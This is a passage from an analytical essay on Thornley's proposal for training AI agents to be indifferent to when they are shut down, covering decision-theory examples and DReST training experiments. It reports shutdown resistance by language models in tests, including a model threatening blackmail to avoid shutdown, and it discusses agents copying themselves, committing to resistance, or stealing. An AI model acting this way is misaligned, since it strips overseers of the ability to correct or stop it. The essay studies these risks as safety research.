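This argument is weaker for shutdown. The agent chooses its cup at random because the user doesn't care which one it picks, but it chooses how long to run at random because developers trained it to for safety. Users may care a lot about whether the agent keeps working, so ordinary rewards could favour giving something up to run longer. Developers would probably have to train against that directly.

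Random choice is also weak evidence of Neutrality. By Thornley's definition, an agent that picks the long trajectory 70 percent of the time lacks a preference, because its choices need to be random but not evenly split. This makes POST itself much easier to satisfy than an exact balance. But a softmax agent with β = 1 would also choose 70–30 if it valued the long trajectory about 0.85 more than the short one. If it used the same values to compare lotteries by their expected value, raising the chance of the long trajectory by 0.8 would be worth 0.68 to it, so it might give up something to do so. For the proposal to work, a trained system that chooses at random must also refuse such trades.

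### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

In Thornley's main example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first step and will probably be shut down before the second. If it resists, it gives up that paperclip but will probably reach the second step, in which it makes two.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping after one step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
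| Chance of stopping after two steps | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips if it stops after one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it stops after two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one trajectory length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it stops after one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it stops after two. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the agent allows it. Resisting has the higher expected total only because it makes the longer trajectory more likely, which doesn't matter to the neutral agent.

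Thornley generalizes the example with a condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC). For every way of resisting, the agent must have some way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. He expects this to hold almost always, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. A last condition, Maximality, covers choices among more than two options. The agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the rest. A neutral agent that meets this condition therefore never resists shutdown when ReSIC holds.

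Any aversion to manipulation, even one worth only 0.001 units, would restrain a perfectly neutral agent, whatever the agent could gain by surviving. The aversion would make resistance slightly worse for every length, and resistance would give the agent nothing it values in return. Thornley therefore thinks that even a weak and patchy aversion would help.

### An agent that is not quite neutral

Training might leave an agent caring a little about its chances of survival. Suppose the agent gives weight *w* to ordinary expected utility and 1 − *w* to a neutral score, the plain average of its totals for the two lengths. Suppose also that the second step yields *M* paperclips instead of two, and the rest of the example stays the same.

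- Allow has an expected total of 1 + 0.1*M* and a neutral score of 1 + 0.5*M*.
- Resist has an expected total of 0.9*M* and a neutral score of 0.5*M*.

Resisting therefore gains 0.8*M* − 1 on the expected total and loses 1 on the neutral score. The agent allows shutdown if

*w*(0.8*M* − 1) < 1 − *w*,

which simplifies to *w* < 1.25/*M*.

| Paperclips in the second step (*M*) | Agent allows shutdown if *w* is below |
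|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 |
| 1 million | 0.00000125 |

At the original stakes, the agent can give more than half its weight to ordinary expected utility and still allow shutdown. With a thousand paperclips in the second step, a weight of about 0.125% is enough to make it resist.

If resisting loses the agent *c* in value and raises the chance of the longer trajectory by *s*, the limit on the weight *w* becomes *c*/(*sM*). This is the earlier limit for an ordinary agent, with *wM* in place of the difference in value between carrying on and stopping, so the range of safe weights also shrinks to nothing as *c* approaches zero. Training could also miss in the other direction and leave an agent with a slight preference for shorter trajectories, which would give up some value to bring shutdown forward.

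The proposal still makes the target easier to state. The right value of *w* is zero in every situation, so engineers can aim for it without knowing what a future opportunity will be worth. A compensating payment has to change with the value of carrying on. But missing the target can do as much damage in either design. If *M* is 1,000, a weight of 1 percent gives the agent the same incentive as an error of 10 in a payment that should be 1,000.

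Another kind of error might leave an agent with a wide but limited gap, so that it ignores length unless one trajectory is better than the other by more than 500 paperclips. The agent would be perfectly neutral for smaller differences, and it wouldn't matter much whether the limit was 490 or 510. But its neutrality could fail completely when it had an opportunity worth 1,000. Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size. That supports the claim that unlimited gaps are possible, but training may still produce limited ones.

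### Making a neutral agent useful

Neutrality by itself leaves too many choices undecided. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 in the next step if nobody has shut it down by then. Taking the dollar is better if the agent stops after one step, and waiting is better if it stops after two. Neither option is better in both cases, so Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent does, even if the chance of an early shutdown is only 1 percent.

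Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent calculates each option's expected utility separately for each length, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It acts like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't change its chances of shutdown, though it may know that it can.

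The sum makes sense only if a unit of utility has a fixed relative size across lengths. To set that relative size, Thornley would train the agent to be exactly indifferent between two lotteries, each with an even chance of stopping after one step or after two. In one lottery, the agent earns $1 only if it stops after one step, and in the other, only if it stops after two. The agent can't have a preferential gap between the lotteries, because any improvement to either one must make the agent prefer it.

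This brings an exact balance back into the design, and training will probably miss it. In the cases that ReSIC covers, the error affects only the agent's usefulness. If the agent gives one-step results a weight of 1.1 instead of 1, it plans as if it had a 52 percent chance of stopping after one step instead of 50 percent. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown is still better for each length, so it has the higher weighted sum whatever positive weights the agent uses. In the investment example, the agent still invests as long as its weight on one-step results is less than twice its weight on two-step results.

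Thornley also proves that a single pair of lotteries fixes the relative scale for every other pair of the same kind, provided the agent's preferences are transitive and it treats swaps between equally good lotteries consistently. An error in the scale would therefore distort all the agent's choices between those two lengths by the same factor. Engineers could deliberately make an agent plan as if one length were half as likely as another by training it to count each dollar at the first length half as much.

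### Free resistance and evidence of power

If resisting shutdown doesn't leave the agent worse off at any trajectory length, ReSIC fails and Neutrality doesn't rule resistance out. Thornley imagines a paperclip maker that builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. The agent isn't trying to survive, and would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. He suggests setting up several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

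An agent is more worrying when it has finished its task and has computing power to spare, because it may give up nothing it values by using some of that power to copy itself to another server. An agent that always prefers more paperclips would rarely be in this position, but one with a limited task could be in it often. Developers could give the agent a small reward for leaving resources unused. The exact size of the reward wouldn't matter if the agent were perfectly neutral, but it would have to grow with the stakes if the agent were imperfectly neutral.

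A neutral agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that copying is the easiest way to build an agent, and that copies would be neutral too. To build a capable agent that wasn't neutral, the original agent would probably have to run its own training process, and people could watch for that more easily than for every form of resistance.

ReSIC can also fail when the agent learns about itself from surviving. Suppose that the paperclip maker makes one fewer paperclip if it resists, as before, but that if it resists and survives, it takes this as evidence of its own power and expects to make 10 paperclips in the second step. If it allows shutdown and gets a second step anyway, it still expects a total of 3. Allowing shutdown is then better for one-step trajectories, by 1 to 0, while resisting is better for two-step trajectories, by 10 to 3.

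With equal weights, Neutrality+ leads the agent to resist shutdown, since 10 is more than 1 + 3. The weights affect safety here, because the agent would allow shutdown only if one-step results counted more than seven times as much as two-step results. With those weights, the money-making agent would take the dollar instead of investing, so no single choice of weights gives the desired result in both examples.

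Thornley expects such cases to be unimportant in practice. An agent that allows shutdown and survives also gets evidence that people are willing to let it pursue its goals, and he expects agents to be less certain of this than of their own power. He points out that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so a neutral agent would resist as little as possible. In his example, this raises its chance of reaching a second step from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

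That reply works if resistance that takes few resources is usually ineffective. A fight over a power supply fits this assumption, but an agent that could avoid shutdown by sending one persuasive message would have an effective way to resist that takes few resources.

### Good news and reckless choices

Neutral agents have a reason to manage the news, because they judge an option partly by how things go when they survive. In Thornley's example, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps and sees a coin toss after the first step. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets a third step but earns nothing in it. If it lands tails, people will probably shut the agent down before the third step, but the agent will earn another $3 if they don't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the coin lands tails.

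The robot doesn't change what the agent earns if the agent stops after two steps. But it makes tails more common among the cases with a third step, which raises the expected total in those cases from $2.50 to about $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot if it costs nothing.

If the agent hasn't built the robot before the toss, it has no reason to resist afterwards. It already knows that the coin landed tails, so resisting would leave it worse off for each length and give it no evidence of a better outcome. The danger is limited to agents that can commit themselves, or a machine they control, to resisting before the toss.

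A high enough cost also removes the incentive to build the robot. If building it takes $1 from the agent's earnings in the first step, not building it is better for each length. With equal weights on the two lengths, I calculate that any cost above about $0.42 is enough under Neutrality+. But if the $3 became $3,000, the cost would have to exceed about $417. Preventing this kind of commitment therefore gets harder as the stakes rise, even with a perfectly neutral agent.

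Neutral agents don't spend extra resources on secrecy, which should help people catch them. If hiding the robot takes slightly more resources than building it openly, the agent builds it openly, even if people will then almost certainly shut it down. Thornley expects the method that takes the fewest resources to be easy to notice in most cases. If that method happens to be hidden, he expects the agent to arrange its own immediate shutdown unless it gets the very best news, and to resist shutdown only in those rare cases.

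The same disregard for survival makes neutral agents reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it gets a second step. It has a 99 percent chance of getting that step after legal work and a 1 percent chance after stealing. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether the agent gets one step or two.

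Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. If they train it to dislike theft enough to make stealing worth 0 in the first step, the agent works instead of stealing. They can repeat this for every fault they find, so only POST has to be right the first time.

That is a strong reply when a mistake costs $2 and people notice it. It helps little if the first reckless choice does irreversible damage, because switching the agent off afterwards doesn't undo it. The threat of shutdown also doesn't deter a neutral agent from causing harm, so developers have to put every harm they want it to avoid into its preferences within each length.

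### Money pumps and pressure to complete preferences

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had for free. Thornley cites the philosopher Johan Gustafsson for money pumps against agents with incomplete preferences. In a constructed example, an agent is on course for a long trajectory with 10 discoveries. Someone offers it a short trajectory with 5 discoveries instead, and it accepts because it has no preference between the two. It is then offered a long trajectory with 9 discoveries in exchange for the short one, and accepts for the same reason. It ends up with one discovery fewer than it would have had without trading, which is worse by its own standards.

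An agent could protect itself by completing its preferences, for instance by ranking the short trajectory equal to the better long one. But its neutrality would then depend on an exact tie again. Thornley points out that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. It could accept the first trade and refuse the second because it remembers what it gave up. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for preferences to depend on the past in this way. Thornley replies that engineers only need agents to be able to behave like this, whether or not it is rational.

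Petersen (2023) answers the objection formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a response to Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that agents with preferential gaps will pursue plans that are worse than others available to them. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable at each point and rules out any that was strictly worse than another such plan it could have followed earlier. In the example, this rules out the second trade.

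Petersen proves that agents using this rule never end up with a plan that is strictly worse than another available one. This holds even under uncertainty if the agents reason backwards from the end of the decision. Their preferences don't have to be complete or even transitive, as long as they don't form a cycle that contains a strict preference.

The rule could still gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. After the first trade in the example, the agent reliably keeps the short trajectory when someone offers it the long one with 9 discoveries, though it originally had no preference between them. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it could equally well have started towards the water.

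This comparison works for an agent that knows what choices lie ahead. For cases with unexpected options but no chance events, Petersen proves that some sets of options remain unranked no matter how many choices the agent faces. He leaves cases with both for later work. He shows that an agent can avoid money pumps without completing its preferences. But completing them would also avoid the pumps, and we can't infer from his results which of the two a training process would favour.

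Under Neutrality+, the gaps may not matter much after training, because the agent has complete preferences between same-length lotteries and Thornley expects it to face only such lotteries in use. However, neutral agents also violate Independence, a standard condition which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. The coin-toss example results from this violation. Before the toss, the agent wants to commit to resisting, but it wouldn't resist afterwards. Gustafsson also describes money pumps for agents that violate Independence, so an agent might want to change its own preferences to avoid them. Thornley again relies on this change being difficult, resource-intensive and easy for people to notice.

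### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents worse at their work, which he calls a high safety tax. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because they would rather have the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning fails because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible length but overlooks that it could make a better length more likely.

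Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. You should pay if that makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Thornley thereby defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's objection is about what the user loses, and the user may still have wanted the longer trajectory.

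In his example, an agent collects coins on a small grid. A run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. A standard agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, while an agent trained to be neutral randomizes between the two lengths. Thorstad notes that the number of coins lost by randomizing can grow without limit as the longer run offers more. Suppose the short run yields 1 coin and the long run 1,000. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 500.5 coins, about half of what it could have collected. With ten equally likely lengths, only one of which offered many coins, it would collect about a tenth.

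The loss could be larger in use, where Thornley expects neutral agents to stop randomizing and refuse to give up anything for more time. With 1,000 paperclips available in the second step of his earlier example, a neutral agent accepts an expected total of 101 when it could have had 900. People trying to switch the agent off would want it to make this sacrifice, but people who would have been glad to let it carry on lose an expected 799 paperclips without gaining anything.

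How often this happens depends partly on what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as the arrival of a specific signal, so that an agent can still protect itself from other things that would stop it working. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot would wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road, because being hit by a car would stop it working but wouldn't change when the signal arrived. People can also extend the agent's running time themselves. The loss is mainly in cases where the agent would have to do something to postpone the signal, such as spending time asking for an extension that its user would have granted.

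Thorstad says that whether this tax is justified depends on how likely agents would be to resist shutdown without POST, and he thinks existing arguments don't settle this. Thornley offers POST as protection in case other defences fail, but users would face the tax even if those defences worked.

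## What do experiments show about how exact training must be?

Experiments suggest that engineers can train a system to choose more or less at random between an early and a late shutdown, and that the rewards don't have to be exact. No experiment has yet produced a system that reliably refuses to give something up to delay its shutdown. Researchers have also tested how language models respond to differently worded shutdown instructions, and how well safety training survives changes to a model's weights, but neither kind of test measures how precisely an agent's preferences balance.

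### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same small environment many times and can't tell one run from another. It earns less for a task if it has already chosen the same trajectory length too often. In run *i*, the reward for collecting a coin of value *c* is

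λ<sup>*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*.

*N* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction (*i* − 1)/*k* is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length if it had divided its earlier runs evenly.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one in seven of its first ten runs. In the eleventh run, the formula multiplies its reward by 0.81 if it chooses the long one again and by about 1.23 if it chooses the short one. The agent has no access to its earlier choices, so it can't alternate and has to choose at random.

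The main environment is a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best short run collects the coin worth 2, and the best long run collects the coin worth 3. For comparison, Thornley and colleagues trained "default" agents whose reward was the value of the coins they collected.

Each agent received two scores. Usefulness is the coin value the agent collects, divided by the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. An agent that collects the best coin in every run scores 1. If half its runs were long and it collected a coin worth 2 instead of 3 in those, it would score ½ + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83. This score leaves out the loss that Thorstad objects to. An agent that always takes the long run can collect 3 each time, while one that chooses each length half the time can average only 2.5,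 but both can score 1.

The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is:

−Σ*p*<sub>l</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>l</sub>,

where *p*<sub>l</sub> is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*. With two lengths, the highest possible score is 1 bit. The last column of this table gives the difference in value that would make a softmax agent with an inverse temperature of 1 choose the same way.

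| Split between two lengths | Neutrality score | Equivalent difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 0 |
| 52/48 | 0.999 | 0.08 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 | 4.6 |

The score stays near its maximum even when an agent clearly leans towards one length. It also measures something different from Neutrality, the condition that an agent never gives up anything to change its chances of being shut down at different times. A softmax agent with a slight preference for long trajectories could score 0.999 and still give up a little to make a long trajectory more likely.

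### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues trained ten DReST agents and ten default agents for 131,072 runs. The DReST agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality, equivalent to a split of about 54/46, and 0.90 for usefulness. The default agents scored 0.20 for neutrality, equivalent to a split of about 97/3, and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents.

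According to a theorem in the paper, any policy that earns the most reward over a series of runs is as neutral as possible. The reward formula doesn't seem to support this for a long series. With λ at 0.9, an agent that chooses a length with probability *p* in every run and always collects everything available earns an expected *p*(1 − 0.1*p*)<sup>*i* − 1</sup> × 0.9<sup>−(*i* − 1)/2</sup> from that length in run *i*. Over the experiment's 64-run series, a 50/50 agent would earn about 66.9 in total and a 70/30 agent about 67.6, because the reward for the neglected length grows large late in the series.

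The trained agents ended up near 50/50 anyway. One possible reason is that the training algorithm scores each choice using only the reward from that run. The 70/30 agent would earn almost four times as much per run, on average, from the length it chose less often, so the algorithm would push it back towards an even split.

The most relevant test for knife edges left out the division by *m*, which normally makes the best short and long runs equally rewarding. Engineers won't always know *m* for a complicated task. Thornley and colleagues kept one coin at a value of 1 and varied the other from 0.01 to 100. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values of the second coin from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose at random even when one length was worth ten times as much as the other.

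Training can tolerate large differences in reward because the discount keeps growing until it offsets them. With λ at 0.9, the discount cancels a tenfold advantage once the agent has chosen the higher-reward length about 22 more times than the other. With λ at 0.8, about 10 more times is enough. Thornley and colleagues therefore suggest lowering λ if engineers can't equalize the rewards well enough.

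However, an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that badly wrong rewards can still produce random choice, but not that they would produce an even split. Thornley's definition of POST requires only random choice, so this is good evidence that POST itself isn't a knife edge in training.

### Neural networks and language models

The agents in these gridworlds learned a separate lookup-table entry for each state, which wouldn't work for more complicated tasks. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a range of gridworlds and tested them on new ones. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with five training runs for each row of this table.

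| Agent | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The default agents were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained on, but the DReST agents were more useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and they suggest that choosing at random stopped the DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

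An average neutrality score of 0.75 is hard to interpret. An agent could get it either by splitting its choices about 79/21 in every gridworld, or by choosing evenly in three quarters of them and always picking the same length in the rest. Cullen and colleagues report that the agents chose at random in each environment, which counts against the second possibility. But the average still doesn't show how uneven the choices were in the worst cases.

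The choice of algorithm matters too. DReST doesn't work with standard methods that learn only the values of actions, such as Q-learning, because they can't learn to choose at random. Orseau and Armstrong had already shown that agents trained with these methods can be interrupted without learning to avoid it. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 test by Jan Leike and colleagues in which Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed interruptions while A2C learned to resist them. DReST offers an approach for algorithms like A2C.

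Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice questions about collecting coins. In training, the higher coin value was at most 25, and in testing, both values were between 30 and 55. In a sample of 1,000 test questions, the DReST model picked the best long trajectory 436 times and the best short one 564 times, and it never picked an inferior option. A model trained on the default reward picked the best long trajectory every time.

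The forum post *Towards shutdownable agents* describes a later version of the work, which used two larger models and a wider variety of tasks. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the long trajectories an average probability of 0.995 on unfamiliar kinds of task, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave them 0.789. After DReST training, the averages were 0.487 and 0.502. Both models almost never chose a trajectory that was worse than another of the same length.

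### Paying to influence shutdown

In all these tests, the agent picked a trajectory of known length, but in real use it would choose between lotteries. DReST training doesn't directly reward the right choice between lotteries. Thornley and colleagues expect the behaviour to carry over, since an agent that willingly chooses at random has no reason to give something up to change the odds.

Cullen and colleagues first tested this by giving Llama-3.2-3B the option of influencing a human overseer. Doing so raised the model's expected reward but reduced human oversight. The default model influenced the overseer in 91 percent of 100 prompts, and the DReST model in 47 percent. This result is hard to interpret because a model that had only learned to pick between two options at random would score about the same.

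The later version has a better test, with 500 prompts that resemble Thornley's paperclip example. In each one, the model can leave its chance of shutdown unchanged or make a long trajectory more likely. The second option has a higher expected score but a lower score for each possible trajectory length, so Neutrality requires the model to reject it.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
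|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

General randomness can't explain these results. It would have pulled both averages towards 0.5, but Qwen's fell well past 0.5 and Llama's moved further away from it. The training therefore carried over to a kind of choice that it hadn't included, as Thornley predicted.

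The two rows of the table lead to different conclusions about safety, though. If the models always took their most likely option, they would almost never influence shutdown. If they instead chose each option with the probability they assigned to it, Qwen would influence shutdown about 30 percent of the time. Over ten independent choices, it would have about a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once. Neutrality requires an agent to reject the costly option reliably, and neither model did that.

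Qwen and Llama also behaved differently in control tests. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so raised its score for each length, was close to indifferent when it didn't affect the score, and weakly opposed it when it lowered the score. This is roughly the pattern that Neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score for each length. It may have learned something closer to leaving shutdown alone, which might be safer but isn't what the theory describes.

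The test has two gaps that matter for how exact training must be. It only offers the models a later shutdown, so an agent that would give something up to be shut down earlier could pass. The even split between long and short trajectories makes a strong preference for short ones unlikely, but not a weak one. The published rates are also averages, so they don't show whether the models become more willing to interfere as the stakes rise.

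A small error in training should show up as the stakes rise. In the paperclip example, an agent that gives 1 percent weight to ordinary expected utility allows shutdown until the second step offers more than 125 paperclips. A test with 2 or 10 paperclips would not reveal the error. Researchers could hold constant what each model loses by interfering with shutdown, gradually raise what it gains, and record the gain at which it first interferes.

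The tests on language models also used hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and in the later version the team read the models' probabilities directly. These tests don't show what a model would do over hours of work with real tools, when it might have to infer that an action affects its shutdown.

### Shutdown tests and wording

Other researchers have tested how language models respond to shutdown when they haven't been specially trained for neutrality. Thorstad calls a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive of these. They had thirteen models work through a list of maths problems, requesting each one by running a command. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

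Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

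The original setup gave the models two conflicting instructions, since they couldn't both finish the problems and let the script run. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, argue that models resisted because they didn't know which instruction took priority. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini suggested that it sometimes suspected a trick, or thought the real puzzle was to finish the problems despite the warning. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that obeying the shutdown instruction mattered more, compliance rose to 100 percent over 1,000 samples.

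A perfect record over 1,000 samples is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and that limit applies only to the prompt tested. But the record is strong evidence that confusion explains much of the original result. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. Models with a strong general drive for self-preservation should have kept resisting.

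BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, also found resistance in one of the original study's conditions. With only 100 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the resistance rate was 8 to 22 percent, compared with a rate of 23.4 percent in the original. The replication also notes that, oddly, models in the original study resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

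Confusion may not explain every case. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The threat went well beyond carrying on with an assigned task. However, Thorstad notes that such tests are limited and that Schlatter's involved no significant harm. All the models named here date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

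These results show that wording can matter a great deal, but they don't show a knife edge. The tests count only resistance to shutdown, so a more forceful instruction can only improve a model's score, and a model too eager to be shut down would score perfectly. To test for a balance, researchers would also have to give models ways to hasten shutdown, and check that they neither resisted nor hastened it.

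### Changes to a model's weights

Another group of experiments changes a model's weights after safety training. Researchers usually measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes adding random changes of increasing size to the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat. Small changes left the model as safe as the original. The paper calls this safe region around the original weights a safety basin and reports wider basins in larger models.

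The researchers were surprised, because earlier work had shown that a little fine-tuning can break a model's safety training. That had suggested that a small change to a safe model's weights, in any direction, would make it unsafe.

The basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) compares the direction in which safety training had moved the weights with a harmful direction perpendicular to it. A model stayed safe when its weights were moved a substantial distance along the first direction, but quickly became unsafe along the second. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model unsafe by moving its weights in a harmful direction, even if most directions are harmless.

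Random tests would rarely detect this. In a model with 7 billion weights, only about 1/84,000 of the length of a random change typically lies along any one direction chosen in advance. A score averaged over random directions, even a hundred of them, is therefore a poor measure of what happens along the few directions that matter most.

The basin also has a sharp boundary. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a model's safety hardly declines until the model crosses that boundary, and then it collapses. One large fine-tuning step can take a model across, while many small steps might keep it inside. A model well inside the basin can still tolerate some error, so the abrupt collapse doesn't make this a knife edge. But engineers who measure only the attack success rate get little warning as the model approaches the boundary.

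Engineers can widen the basin, so that safety declines more slowly as changes to the model grow. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares versions of Qwen 2.5 7B after ordinary fine-tuning and after three methods designed to preserve or restore safety, and finds that its own method produced a broader basin.

More recent results are less reassuring about small changes. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained for safety. The model became easier to attack when researchers added noise to its weights or stored its numbers with less precision. The effect was larger with stronger noise, and when they stored both the weights and the network's internal signals in four bits. Further training designed for robustness reduced the damage in most cases. These findings are compatible with a basin, since rounding every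 number to four bits isn't a small change, but they show that ordinary compression can reach the basin's edge.

### From refusals to balanced preferences

A model can be sensitive to changes in wording, weights or preferences. A new instruction changes the model's estimate of what people want from it, while a change in the weights produces a slightly different model. A knife-edge solution depends on the balance of the model's preferences.

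A model can be sensitive to wording even when it is far from indifferent between its options. If it gives priority to whichever instruction seems more important, a clearer sentence may reverse a strong preference. A model that obeys every version of a shutdown instruction in a test might still resist when carrying on is worth much more to it. The maths test couldn't reveal this, because shutting down would have left only a few problems unanswered.

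Weights and preferences are more closely linked, because changing the weights can change how a model ranks its options. But a model only has to prefer refusing a harmful request to complying with it, and if that preference is clear, a shift in values small enough to matter only in a near-tie will not change its choice. A wide safety basin is therefore expected for refusals, and is little evidence about behaviour that depends on an exact balance.

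Evidence of fragility is more informative. If light fine-tuning or compression can overturn a refusal, even though refusal has a margin, it could presumably also upset a tie. Such results support the worry that a tie wouldn't survive later changes to a model, even if training had achieved one.

Researchers could use the same methods to test this directly. They could add noise to a model trained with DReST, compress it, or fine-tune it on unrelated tasks, and then measure how much it would give up to delay or hasten its shutdown. The split between long and short trajectories would be a poor substitute for this measurement, because it could stay close to 50/50 even if the model became willing to give something up. The split could also drift to 70/30 while the model still refused to give up anything to change when it shuts down, and that refusal is all Thornley's proposal needs.
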